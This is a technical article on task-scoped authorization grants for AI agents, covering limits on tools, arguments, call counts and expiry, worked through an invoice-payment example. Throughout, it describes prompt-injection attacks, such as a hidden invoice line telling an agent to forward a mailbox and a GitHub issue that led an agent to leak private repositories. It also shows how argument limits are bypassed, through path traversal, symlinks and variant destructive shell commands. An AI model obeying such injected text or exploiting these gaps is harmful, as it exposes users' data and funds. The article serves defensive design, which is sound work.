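# Task-scoped authority for AI agents: limits on tools, arguments, uses and time, and what they cannot prove about intent

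## What a task-scoped grant is and the problem it answers

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as reading a particular file or sending a payment. A task-scoped grant is a record of what the agent may do for one task. It lists the tools the agent may call, the argument values it may pass, how many calls it may make and when the permission expires. It is usually a signed token that software outside the model can check. Such grants are an alternative to the common practice of giving an agent one broad key for every task.

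Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to pay Acme's March invoice of 1,200 euros and email the receipt to the accountant. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns a request like this into action. The agent program sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns output that selects a tool and fills in its arguments. The program makes that call and passes the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model or the program determines that the job is finished. Paying Acme's invoice and sending the receipt takes about three calls, one each to read the file, make the payment and send the email.

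The model never connects to the bank. It writes requests, and other software holds the bank credentials and carries out the requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, says that "the model proposes" and the surrounding system must decide whether to authorize. The component that applies the decision is called the enforcement point. It receives each tool call before the tool does, and allows or refuses it. It has to sit outside the agent, because text that subverts an agent can also subvert safeguards running inside it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) gives the extreme case of an agent that can rewrite its own policy files and so has no effective policy.

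### Standing authority

An enforcement point will block little if the agent's credentials permit nearly everything. Standing authority, which security texts call "ambient authority", is authority an agent holds regardless of its task. Its simplest form is an API key, a long secret string that a service accepts from anyone who presents it. Coding agents often acquire such keys without anyone deliberately granting them. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that these agents inherit any credentials already in the developer's environment, such as a GitHub token or a cloud login.

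OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your calendar, improves on this. The user logs in at an authorization server and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The server then gives the app an access token, and the app never sees the user's password. But the scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient or the task, and "files.read" doesn't specify which documents are relevant. A token with a general payments scope would let the assistant pay Acme 1,200 euros, but it would also let it pay a stranger 9,000 unless the bank had its own limit.

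The best evidence of how common standing authority is comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% relied on a static token or API key, and 30% used OAuth. The 41% is probably less alarming than it sounds, since most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, though one exposed over 5,000 internal customer records. Ganesan cites a separate analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. The two counts cover different populations, since open-source servers often run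 on one person's machine, where a pasted key is the easiest thing to set up.

Surveys of companies suggest the same pattern, though they call for more caution. In early 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published a survey, commissioned by the identity company Strata, in which 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents and 43% usernames and passwords. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43% of organizations run agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them operate under a human user's identity. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* reports that every organization surveyed used persistent credentials for its agents. That survey comes from Akeyless, which sells credential management, and its broad definition of persistent credentials, which includes OAuth tokens, makes the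 result less significant than it appears. Its more useful finding is that only 45% used any short-lived credentials.

Operators grant agents broad permissions and leave those permissions in place, partly for convenience. Surapani and colleagues also identify a structural reason, which is that nobody knows in advance which tool or file an agent will need for a task.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

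For decades, companies have given ordinary software credentials with broad access, with mixed results. Agents are different because the text they read can change what they do. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Acme's invoice might contain a line in white type with an instruction to forward the finance mailbox to an outside address. The model receives the manager's request and the invoice as text in the same context, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

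This has happened outside the laboratory. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan summarizes, a malicious issue posted in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent's only token covered every repository the user could access.

Models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the rate can't reach zero against an attacker who keeps inventing new approaches. They reason that the legitimacy of an instruction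 depends on context, and an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks proper. A defender who tightens the rules enough to stop this will start blocking legitimate flows. Even if they are wrong, 2% is a high rate when a successful attack can expose an entire mailbox and the attacker can send the same message to thousands of agents.

The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination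 for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious patch. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse names in its own system directory either, since some users may have legitimate access to it. A special check for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Hardy attributes the fault to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters". It should write debugging output on the user's authority and statistics on its own, but it couldn't indicate which authority it was using for a given write. The staff added a system call to switch between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities.

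An agent that obeys a hostile invoice also serves two masters. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* identifies them as the person who gave it the job and whatever document or tool description it last retrieved. The invoice's author has no right to read the finance mailbox, but the agent does, and it uses that permission to carry out the invoice's instruction. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the result: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The mail server accepts the request because the agent's token is valid.

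The parallel is imperfect, though. Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, and its programmers knew which write was for statistics and which was for the user. They lacked only a way to express it. In an agent, the model works out what each call is for as it goes along, and injected text interferes with that step. This is why *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The NCSC advises reducing the risk and impact of an attack instead of hoping for a mitigation that fixes prompt injection, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. Limiting what the agent can do is the most direct way to reduce the impact.

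### The older remedy

Hardy's solution was the capability, which combines an object's identity with the permission to use it. Tymshare's system kept the two separate. A user running the compiler would give it a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write only to that file on the user's behalf. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not make the compiler write there. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object it names. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), which proposes a grant format for agents, traces the idea to Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 work.

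Saltzer and Schroeder also stated the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or an error. The principle limits an agent effectively only when "the job" means the task at hand, because the set of privileges needed for everything the agent might do is very large. An office assistant, for example, might pay invoices on Monday and search personnel files on Tuesday. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) draws this conclusion for software development. It proposes deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent fixing a failing test does not also gain write access to the release pipeline, and using short-lived credentials for each operation.

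### The life of a grant

A task-scoped grant is roughly a capability with an expiry time and rules about arguments. To request one, a person or planning component works out what the task requires, such as one file, one payment and one email to pay Acme, and asks for matching authority. Kasselman and colleagues place this translation from task to authority in a planning step before the agent requests authorization, but they treat the method as out of scope, which is a major omission.

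Next, the issuer signs the grant. In Niyikiza's design, the issuer is a service that first verifies the agent's identity and the requested authority. In Ganesan's design, which is not yet fully implemented, a human signs with a passkey, a device-held key that replaces a password. In both designs, the grant names a holder, the party that has both the grant and a private key bound to it. The holder should be the agent program and never the model, since Kasselman and colleagues forbid the model any access to credentials. Hiding the key prevents the model from leaking it, but the model can still misuse the grant by asking the program to make a call.

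The holder may then narrow the grant before passing it to another agent, for example by giving a mail-sending helper only the email permission. Under Niyikiza's rules, passing on a grant can never increase the authority it carries.

When the agent makes a tool call, the program presents the grant along with a fresh signature made with the private key. The signature proves possession of the key, so a thief who copies only the grant can't use it. The enforcement point checks the signatures, any narrowing steps and the expiry time, then compares the tool's name and each argument with what the grant permits. In Niyikiza's design, it can do this with only the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer. To limit the number of uses, the enforcement point must also keep a record of earlier calls. Once the expiry time passes, it refuses the grant, so nobody has to remember to cancel it.

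Niyikiza's format and the framework from Kasselman and colleagues are both Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft expires within six months unless its authors renew it, and they may change or replace it at any time. Niyikiza's, dated 15 June 2026, expires on 17 December 2026. Both are individual drafts, so neither has any standing as a standard. They are good evidence of how engineers propose to build grants, but they don't show that anyone has adopted them.

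### The invoice grant

In plain words, the grant for the office manager's request would permit the assistant to:

- read one file, Acme's March invoice;
- pay one named account, Acme's, at most 1,200 euros, once, within ten minutes;
- email one address, the accountant's, once.

With the hostile line back in the invoice, the assistant tries to forward the finance mailbox. The enforcement point blocks the call because the grant includes no permission to read mail and permits only one recipient. It also blocks the call if the hidden text prompts a payment to a different account or a second payment to Acme. However thoroughly the invoice has misled the model, these calls are blocked because the enforcement point checks them against the grant and doesn't read the invoice.

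The grant still permits some bad outcomes. The assistant could email the accountant a false notice that Acme has changed its bank details, or pay 1,200 euros for an invoice that the manager's colleague settled yesterday. Any task-scoped grant therefore raises two questions: how much harm it rules out, and whether a permitted call is one the user actually wanted.

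## Limits on tools and arguments

A grant can only be as narrow as its format allows, and ordinary OAuth offers only a list of strings. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines a scope as a list of space-separated, case-sensitive strings, each of which adds some access. The authorization server defines the strings. Gmail, for example, has a scope named `gmail.send`, which Google describes as "Send email on your behalf." The syntax would let a bank define a much narrower scope, such as `pay:acme:1200`, but it would have no meaning on other servers, and the bank would need a new string for every combination of payee and amount.

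*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) lets an app include structured data in an OAuth request, as a list of objects in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. In the main example, the object describes a transfer of 123.50 euros to Merchant A and includes the merchant's account number. The authorization server uses these details to ask the user for consent, and the server and the bank then enforce what the user agreed to. The IETF has approved this specification, but not the Internet-Drafts that build on it.

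The server must reject any object with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field. An app can still easily request more access than it needs, because each object requests every combination of the values it lists. An object that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations. An app that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

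Lodderstedt and colleagues let each service decide what most fields mean, so one bank could treat the amount as a ceiling and another as the exact sum. There is also no standard way to tell whether one request covers less access than another, since "write" may include "read" on one service and not on the next. An agent that uses a bank, a mail server and a file store might have to handle three vocabularies.

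### One vocabulary for every tool

Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens use a single object type within this OAuth format for any tool. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which supplies the reference implementation and so has an interest in the proposal's success. The latest draft, from June 2026, is the second, after one from March. Niyikiza addressed it to the IETF's OAuth working group, which has not adopted it. A similar draft from September, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), is supposed to converge with it, so the details below may change.

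The central part of the token is a map from tool names to rules about their arguments. The enforcement point rejects calls to any tool that isn't in the map. It compares names character by character, so `Send_Payment` does not match `send_payment`.

A list of allowed tools stops an agent from searching a file store when its job is to summarize a chat. It does not stop what *ToolFence* (2026) calls a within-tool attack, in which a hostile message changes the account number but the agent still calls the payment tool the user expected. Surapani and colleagues likewise criticize systems that restrict only which tools are available, because each remaining tool keeps all its power. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents, rely on the expected shape of a tool's arguments, such as whether an amount is a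 number, and neither compares the actual values with a policy by default.

Niyikiza defines nine types of argument constraint:

| Type | What the argument must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | equal one value | Acme's account number |
| `range` | be a number within bounds, either of which the issuer may leave out | an amount from 0 to 1,200 |
| `one_of` | appear on a list | either of two invoice files |
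| `not_one_of` | stay off a list | any supplier except two in dispute |
| `contains` | be an array that includes every listed item | recipients including the accountant |
| `subset` | be an array with nothing beyond the listed items | recipients drawn only from the finance team |
| `wildcard` | be present, with any value | an email's subject line |
| `all` | satisfy every rule nested inside | `contains` and `subset` together |
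| `any` | satisfy at least one nested rule | an amount of exactly 1,200, or below 50 |

The array rules are easy to get wrong. If the mail tool takes a list of recipients, a `subset` rule that allows only the accountant would also accept an empty list. A `contains` rule that names the accountant would accept the accountant plus a stranger. The issuer needs both rules, inside `all`, to limit the recipients to the accountant. `not_one_of` is also risky, because it accepts every value the issuer didn't think to exclude.

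### The invoice grant as JSON

Here is the office manager's grant in this format, without the identifiers, keys and signature that a complete token includes. The tool names, file names and account number are invented.

```json
{
  "iat": 1775034000,
  "exp": 1775034600,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "read_file": {
        "path": { "constraint_type": "exact",
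                  "value": "/invoices/acme-2026-03.pdf" }
      },
      "send_payment": {
        "to_account": { "constraint_type": "exact",
                        "value": "DE89370400440532013000" },
        "amount": { "constraint_type": "range",
                    "min": 0, "max": 1200 },
        "currency": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "EUR" }
      },
      "send_email": {
        "to": { "constraint_type": "exact",
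                "value": "accountant@office.example" },
        "subject": { "constraint_type": "wildcard" },
        "body": { "constraint_type": "wildcard" },
        "attachment": { "constraint_type": "exact",
                        "value": "/receipts/acme-2026-03.pdf" }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The first two numbers are the times of issue and expiry in seconds, ten minutes apart. The amount needs a lower bound because a `range` with no `min` would accept a payment of minus 5,000 euros. The attachment rule only works if the payment tool saves receipts under predictable names, because the issuer has to name the file before it exists. Otherwise the issuer has to use `wildcard`, which would let the agent attach any file the mail tool can open.

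The manager's plain-language grant was for one payment and one email, but the core format cannot express that limit. Niyikiza leaves the number of calls to other controls, such as rate limits.

### Three calls

Now suppose the assistant makes these calls while the grant is valid:

```
A  send_payment(to_account="DE89370400440532013000",
                amount=1200, currency="EUR")

B  send_payment(to_account="GB33BUKB20201555555555",
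                amount=1200, currency="EUR")

C  send_email(to="accountant@office.example",
              bcc="copies@stranger.example",
              subject="Acme receipt", body="Receipt attached.",
              attachment="/receipts/acme-2026-03.pdf")
```

The enforcement point allows call A. It finds `send_payment` in the map, confirms that the call and the map have the same three argument names, and tests each value against its rule. Call B fails the last check because the account isn't Acme's.

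In call C, every value that the grant mentions is correct, but the call also includes a `bcc` argument that would send a hidden copy to a stranger. The issuer wrote no rule for `bcc`, perhaps without knowing that the tool had such an argument. The enforcement point still refuses the call, because Niyikiza's draft requires "closed-world mode". Once a tool has a rule for any argument, the enforcement point must refuse any call that includes an argument without one. It must also refuse a call that leaves out an argument the rules name. If the assistant sent the payment without a currency, for example, the bank might fill in a default that the issuer never considered.

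This strictness is a problem for the many tools that have optional arguments, because the core format has no optional rules. Under the grant above, an email without a subject line fails, even though any subject would pass. An issuer who wants to allow a `cc` to one colleague has to make that `cc` compulsory.

If the issuer writes `"send_email": {}`, with no rules, the agent may call the tool with any arguments. Adding even one rule makes the grant strict. It would be safer to make issuers request unrestricted use explicitly, since a hurried developer is likely to leave the brackets empty.

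Closed-world mode deals with arguments the issuer didn't foresee. A related rule covers constraint types that an enforcement point hasn't implemented, which can happen because issuers may use additional types from a proposed public registry. The enforcement point must then refuse the call, because skipping the unfamiliar constraint and checking only the rest would silently remove a limit that the issuer had signed. As a result, a valid grant may fail at a bank with older software.

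The protection covers only the rules about arguments. Elsewhere in the token, enforcement points must ignore fields they don't recognize. If an issuer added `"max_uses": 1` beside the expiry time to supply the missing use count, an enforcement point without special support for that field would ignore the limit without warning the issuer.

Developers disagree about how much to tell an agent after a refusal. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes the Open Agent Passport, a rival format that returns a reason code and an explanation, such as that the recipient isn't on the approved list. This helps an honest agent correct a mistake or tell the user what went wrong. *KAIJU* (2026) returns only a generic failure, so that a hijacked model can't use explanations to probe for gaps. An explanation seems harmless for the invoice grant, because knowing that only Acme's account is permitted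 doesn't help anyone pay a different one. Secrecy is more useful when the policy is a list of forbidden patterns, because an attacker who learned the patterns could rephrase a request to avoid them.

These limits work only if software stops the disallowed call. Uchibeke lists a LangChain callback, a function the framework runs when a tool starts, as one of the passport's enforcement hooks. But *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* points out that LangChain doesn't block a call based on a callback's return value. An adapter that only returned "deny" would let the tool run, so it has to halt the call by some other means.

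### Where argument limits break

The enforcement point compares text from the model with text from the issuer. The tool then acts on a file, a bank account or a person. Niyikiza makes the tool responsible for matching the argument to the correct resource, and the grant offers no protection if the tool matches it to the wrong one.

A rule that checks only the text of a file path can allow access to the wrong file. Suppose an issuer wants to allow everything in the `/invoices` folder and writes a rule that accepts any path beginning with `/invoices/`. The path `/invoices/../payroll/salaries.xlsx` passes, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the tool opens the payroll file. The checker has to normalize the path, which means working out such steps, before comparing it with the rule. Niyikiza sketches an additional constraint type that does this, `path_containment`, but only as an illustration.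 Even a normalized path can lead to the wrong file, because a file system may contain links, which are names that lead to files stored elsewhere. If someone replaces the March invoice with a link to the payroll file, a request for that invoice will still pass the `exact` rule in the invoice grant.

Free text is harder to limit because there is usually no sensible list of permitted values. The invoice grant uses `wildcard` for the email body, so it can't stop the false notice about Acme's bank details. The core types can't limit the body's length either. Uchibeke acknowledges that the Open Agent Passport has the same gap, since it checks actions and not content. Search queries pose a similar problem. The March version of Niyikiza's *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026) gave an example rule that accepted any query containing the word "public", which would also have let through "non-public salaries".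 The June version replaces it with two fixed phrases, which is safe but leaves the tool with too few possible searches to be very useful.

With shell commands and SQL, the database query language, a single argument contains a whole program. A rule that forbids `rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on a computer, misses `rm -r -f /` and `find / -delete`. Permitting only exact commands is better but still leaves gaps. The command `npm test` runs whatever test script a project's settings specify, and a coding agent can often edit those settings. Uchibeke cites guidance from the chipmaker NVIDIA that application-level controls are insufficient here, because the application can no longer monitor what happens once it hands control to another process. The usual answer is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. For databases, a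 simpler fix is often to replace `run_query(sql)` with a tool such as `get_invoice(number)`, whose argument a rule can usefully constrain.

Other identifiers are less precise than they look. If the payment tool accepted a nickname such as "acme" and looked up the account in an address book, anyone who could edit the address book could redirect the money without changing the grant. An email address may belong to a mailing list. A tool that counts in cents would treat the number 1,200 as twelve euros. A tool's maker can also change these meanings after the issuer has signed. The March draft recommended including a version number or a fingerprint of the tool's definition in its name, so that everyone would be reasoning about the same tool. The June draft drops that advice, which seems like a mistake.

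Two systems try to check the resource instead of the string. *AIRGuard* (2026) converts each call into a standard description, including the kind of action, the concrete object it affects and the change it would cause, and applies its policy to that description. Different tools can then share a common set of rules, but the protection is only as good as the conversion. *KAIJU* is based on the view that a general agent framework can't have enough information about every resource. A drone operator knows where the no-fly zones are, and a company's directory server records who belongs to which group. *KAIJU* therefore sends the tool's name and arguments to an outside service that has this information, and refuses the call if the service doesn't answer. This is probably the more reliable approach for valuable resources, but it means a grant can't be checked offline.

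Some tools take arguments that don't show what the call will do. An agent that operates a web browser may call `click(412, 230)`, and no rule about those two numbers can distinguish "Save draft" from "Pay now". Structured arguments cause a milder problem. If a payment tool takes the amount and currency together as one object, as in the transfer example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, Niyikiza's `range` can't check the amount inside it. For browsers, the check can move to a lower layer. Uchibeke describes ceLLMate, which maps the browser's web requests to meaningful actions and blocks any that its policy doesn't permit. It stopped all 12 simulated injection attacks in its test and added 7–15% to response times. However, 12 attacks is a small test, and someone has to produce the map for each website.

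### Expressive rules and comparable rules

A richer language for writing rules could patch many of these failures. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) lets policies match arguments against regular expressions, which describe text patterns. *Progent* (2025) has rules that allow or forbid a call when its arguments meet a logical condition. Niyikiza's March draft was also more expressive than the June one, with thirteen constraint types. The June draft removed four of them: `pattern` for file-style wildcards, `regex` for regular expressions, `not` for negation, and `cel` for conditions written in the Common Expression Language, a small programming language.

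The retreat came about because a holder may narrow a grant and pass it on, and an enforcement point must then confirm that the new rule permits nothing the old one forbade. This is trivial for numbers, since "at most 500" is narrower than "at most 1,200". It can be very hard for arbitrary text patterns or program code, and two pieces of software may reach different answers. The March draft used crude tests instead. It accepted a new regular expression only if it was identical to the old one, so a holder could narrow it only by choosing a single matching value. A new `cel` condition had to repeat the old one word for word in brackets and then add further conditions, also in brackets. Without the brackets, a holder could add `|| true`, meaning "or true", to the end of the rule and make it accept everything.

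Even a crude test of whether one grant is narrower than another can be wrong. In the March draft, the pattern `/data/*` matched only files directly inside `/data`, because the asterisk did not match slashes. Yet the comparison rule accepted `/data/reports/*` as a narrower version of it. The new grant would have permitted access to `/data/reports/q3.pdf`, which the original did not. This is a small slip in a careful document, but it is a good reason to keep the core vocabulary simple.

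Niyikiza allows richer rules. Anyone may register a new constraint type if it comes with a comparison procedure that always finishes, gives the same answer in every implementation and never approves a rule that widens authority. The procedure may reject some rules that are actually narrower. *Progent* shows that comparison is possible for a fairly expressive language. It uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, to determine whether one policy narrows or expands another. Uchibeke's passport is closer to Niyikiza's position because it limits conditions to comparisons and list membership.

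For paying an invoice, simple rules are mostly enough, and the office manager has some chance of reading them. Their main shortcoming is that each rule checks only one argument of one call. By contrast, the policies in *Sapien* (2026) describe permitted sequences of calls and can carry a value from one call to the next. A policy could require the payment to come before the email and the attachment to be the file that the payment tool returned, which would solve the problem of the receipt's unpredictable name. The enforcement point would then have to store the whole history of the task. *Sapien* also allows conditions in ordinary English, which a language model evaluates. Such a condition could forbid an email body that announces new bank details, which no list of values can do. But an attacker may have influenced the text that the model reads, so the model could be manipulated too.

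## Limits on time and number of uses

The office manager's grant lasts ten minutes. On every call, the enforcement point compares the grant's issue and expiry times with its own clock. Clocks on different computers rarely agree exactly, so Niyikiza recommends accepting a grant whose issue time is up to 30 seconds in the future. The expiry time has no such allowance, so if the bank's clock runs 20 seconds fast, the grant ends 20 seconds early.

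Enforcement points must also refuse any grant whose total lifetime exceeds a fixed maximum. Niyikiza suggests 90 days, but only as an outer limit. The first grant should last as long as the whole task, and the grant an agent presents with a call should last about as long as that call.

### Why grants expire quickly

Suppose the manager learns three minutes in that a colleague has already paid Acme, and wants to revoke the grant. An enforcement point that checks grants offline can't detect this, because the manager's decision changes neither the grant nor the issuer's public key. The grant keeps working for another seven minutes. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and calls this trade-off inherent in offline checking. Without revocation, a short lifetime limits how long an unwanted grant keeps working. It also limits the damage if someone steals the holder's private key, because the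 thief can use the grant's full authority until it expires.

Other designs keep revocation. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another individual Internet-Draft, includes real-time "cascading" revocation, in which cancelling one grant also cancels those derived from it. Each cancellation then has to reach every enforcement point. An enforcement point that loses its connection must either refuse valid calls or risk accepting cancelled grants.

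### Expiry by the clock and by the task

The assistant may need only 40 seconds to pay Acme and email the receipt. For the remaining nine minutes and 20 seconds, the grant is useful only to an attacker. tianpan.co's *Consent Decay in Agentic Systems* recommends tying expiry to the end of the task. A gateway service would issue a credential when the task starts and invalidate it when the task ends.

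Ending authority when a task finishes is hard because the gateway has to recognize where tasks begin and end, and clean up when an agent fails halfway. tianpan.co calls these engineering problems with known solutions, which seems optimistic. A crashed agent never reports that it has finished, and a hijacked one can keep its access by not reporting it. For an open-ended job such as "keep the accounts tidy", it isn't clear what finishing would mean. A time limit is still necessary as a backstop.

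A grant can also end too soon. Suppose the assistant pays Acme in the second minute, but the bank doesn't produce a receipt until the eleventh. By then the grant has expired, so the enforcement point refuses the email to the accountant, who never hears about a payment that has already gone through. The program could avoid some of these half-finished tasks by checking, before it pays, that enough time remains for the later steps.

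The assistant can't extend the grant itself, because a derived grant can't expire later than its parent. It has to ask the issuer for a new one. Niyikiza considers this easy as long as the issuer is reachable, and accepts longer lifetimes for devices with unreliable connections. It takes more effort in Ganesan's design, where a person has to approve the new grant with a passkey. If grants expire often, that person will probably start approving new ones without reading them.

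Renewal also creates a risk, because an issuer that signs the original grant again permits another payment of up to 1,200 euros. A safe renewal would cover only the email, so the issuer has to keep track of which steps the assistant has completed.

### Replay

While a grant is valid, an attacker may copy a legitimate request and send it again, which is known as a replay. Proof of possession makes this harder, because the agent program's fresh signature covers the details of one call. Here is the record that the program signs for the payment to Acme in Niyikiza's format, with invented, shortened identifiers:

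```json
{
  "jti": "call-7f3a",
  "iat": 1775034120,
  "aat_id": "grant-acme-03",
  "aat_tool": "send_payment",
  "hta": { "to_account": "DE89370400440532013000",
           "amount": 1200, "currency": "EUR" }
}
```

The enforcement point checks the signature and then confirms that the tool and arguments in the record match those in the call. Before comparing the arguments, it converts them to a standard form, so that 1200 and 1200.0 count as the same amount. A thief who intercepts the record can't change the account number without invalidating the signature, but can still resend the same record with the same call.

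The timestamp limits how long this works. The enforcement point accepts a record only if the time of signing, `iat`, is within 30 seconds of its own clock. It therefore accepts a record stamped 12:00:00 from 11:59:30 to 12:00:30. If the agent's clock and the bank's clock agree, the thief has only the last 30 seconds, because the record doesn't exist until 12:00:00. If the agent's clock is 30 seconds fast, the program creates the record at 11:59:30 by the bank's clock, and the thief has the full minute. For cloud servers with well-synchronized clocks, Niyikiza suggests a tolerance of 5 to 10 seconds.

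Repeating a call within a minute is harmless if the call only reads an invoice, but repeating a payment call could pay the invoice twice. For calls that are irreversible or have significant side effects, Niyikiza requires the enforcement point to store the `jti`, a random identifier, of each record it accepts and to refuse any repeat. It can delete an identifier once the record's timestamp is too old to be accepted, so the store stays small. If several enforcement points would accept the same grant, they must share this store, or each record must use an optional field to name the one enforcement point it is meant for.

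The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed payment authorizations called mandates. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) found that, as of February 2026, AP2 required signatures and expiry times but did not require a check that each mandate was used only once. Someone who copied a mandate from a debugging log could replay it until it expired, and so could a faulty retry loop.

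In a simulation by Lan and colleagues, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the replays, while one that also recorded used mandates stopped all of them. That result follows almost directly from how they built the two verifiers. The more useful finding is that the second verifier took only about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions per second.

### Counting uses

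Refusing repeated signatures doesn't limit how often the agent acts, because its program can sign a new record for every call. Under Niyikiza's draft, the assistant could pay Acme 1,200 euros five times in ten minutes, each time with a new valid signature.

The number of uses left can't be stored in a signed token, because updating it would break the signature and the holder could present an old copy anyway. Something outside the token has to keep the count. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a token format that includes a spending ceiling in dollars. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that this ceiling applies to each token separately, and the surrounding software has to track total spending. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assigns that job to infrastructure that the agent doesn't control, which prevents a hijacked agent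 from resetting the total.

The enforcement point also has to check and update the count in a single indivisible step, or simultaneous calls can exceed the limit. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) demonstrates this failure using the cost of model calls instead of tool permissions. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units. Each checked the budget, made a call that cost 23 units, and only then recorded the cost. All three passed the check before any had recorded a cost, so they spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. When the program reserved the money before each call, and let only one agent reserve at a time, they never overspent. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the failure happens but don't measure how common it is. Khan also lists 11 reports of the same problem in real agent software.

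### The sibling problem

Suppose the manager's grant allows one payment, and the enforcement point supports this limit. The assistant derives a payment grant for each of two helpers, perhaps because the first was slow to respond. Both grants name Acme's account, allow up to 1,200 euros and permit one use. Each obeys the rule that a child grant may have no more authority than its parent, since it permits the same number of uses as the manager's grant.

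What happens next depends on where the enforcement point keeps the count:

| Attempted payment | A separate counter for each grant | One counter, on the parent grant |
|---|---|---|
| Helper A pays 1,200 | allowed: A's first use | allowed: the parent's only use |
| Helper B pays 1,200 | allowed: B's first use | refused |
| The assistant pays 1,200 | allowed: its own first use | refused |

With separate counters, the helpers pay Acme 2,400 euros between them. The assistant can then bring the total to 3,600, because its own grant still works. Neil, a participant on the OAuth mailing list, pointed out in a June 2026 reply to Niyikiza that creating a derived token removes nothing, so the parent tokens remain valid. Storing used signatures doesn't prevent this, because each of the three payments has a different signature. Zhu and Wang conclude that narrowing authority and conserving a budget are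 independent properties. A holder can copy a permission to two children without widening it, but both children can then spend the same last dollar.

The shared counter fits Niyikiza's format fairly well. Each call includes the whole chain of grants, so the enforcement point can identify the parent and record the payment on its counter. In a longer chain, it would record the payment against every grant, so a limit at any level would apply to everything below it. The assistant can still create the helpers' grants offline, because only the payment requires the counter.

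The alternative is to move uses from parent to child instead of copying them. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's budget when the parent hands over work. Once the assistant gives its one permitted payment to the first helper, it has none left for the second. Trusted software has to do the subtraction, because a dishonest holder could otherwise give away the same use twice.

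The number of uses a parent gives a child also needs to be checked. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so a parent with ten uses could give a child minus five and end up with fifteen. The next version fixed this.

### Several enforcement points

A shared counter only works if every enforcement point can reach it. Suppose the bank has enforcement points in Frankfurt and Dublin, each with its own copy of the count, and the connection between them fails. Helper A sends its payment to Frankfurt and helper B sends one to Dublin. Both copies show one use remaining, so both payments go through. When the connection returns, both copies show zero, which looks correct even though Acme has received the money twice.

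Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can fix this while keeping both locations fully available. Suppose each must be able to approve the payment using only local information. Frankfurt's information is the same whether Dublin has been idle or has just approved a payment. Frankfurt must therefore approve in both cases, and in one of them its approval exceeds the limit.

The bank must either refuse payments whenever an enforcement point can't reach the shared counter or assign the single use to one location in advance. Refusing is probably right for an invoice, which can wait an hour.

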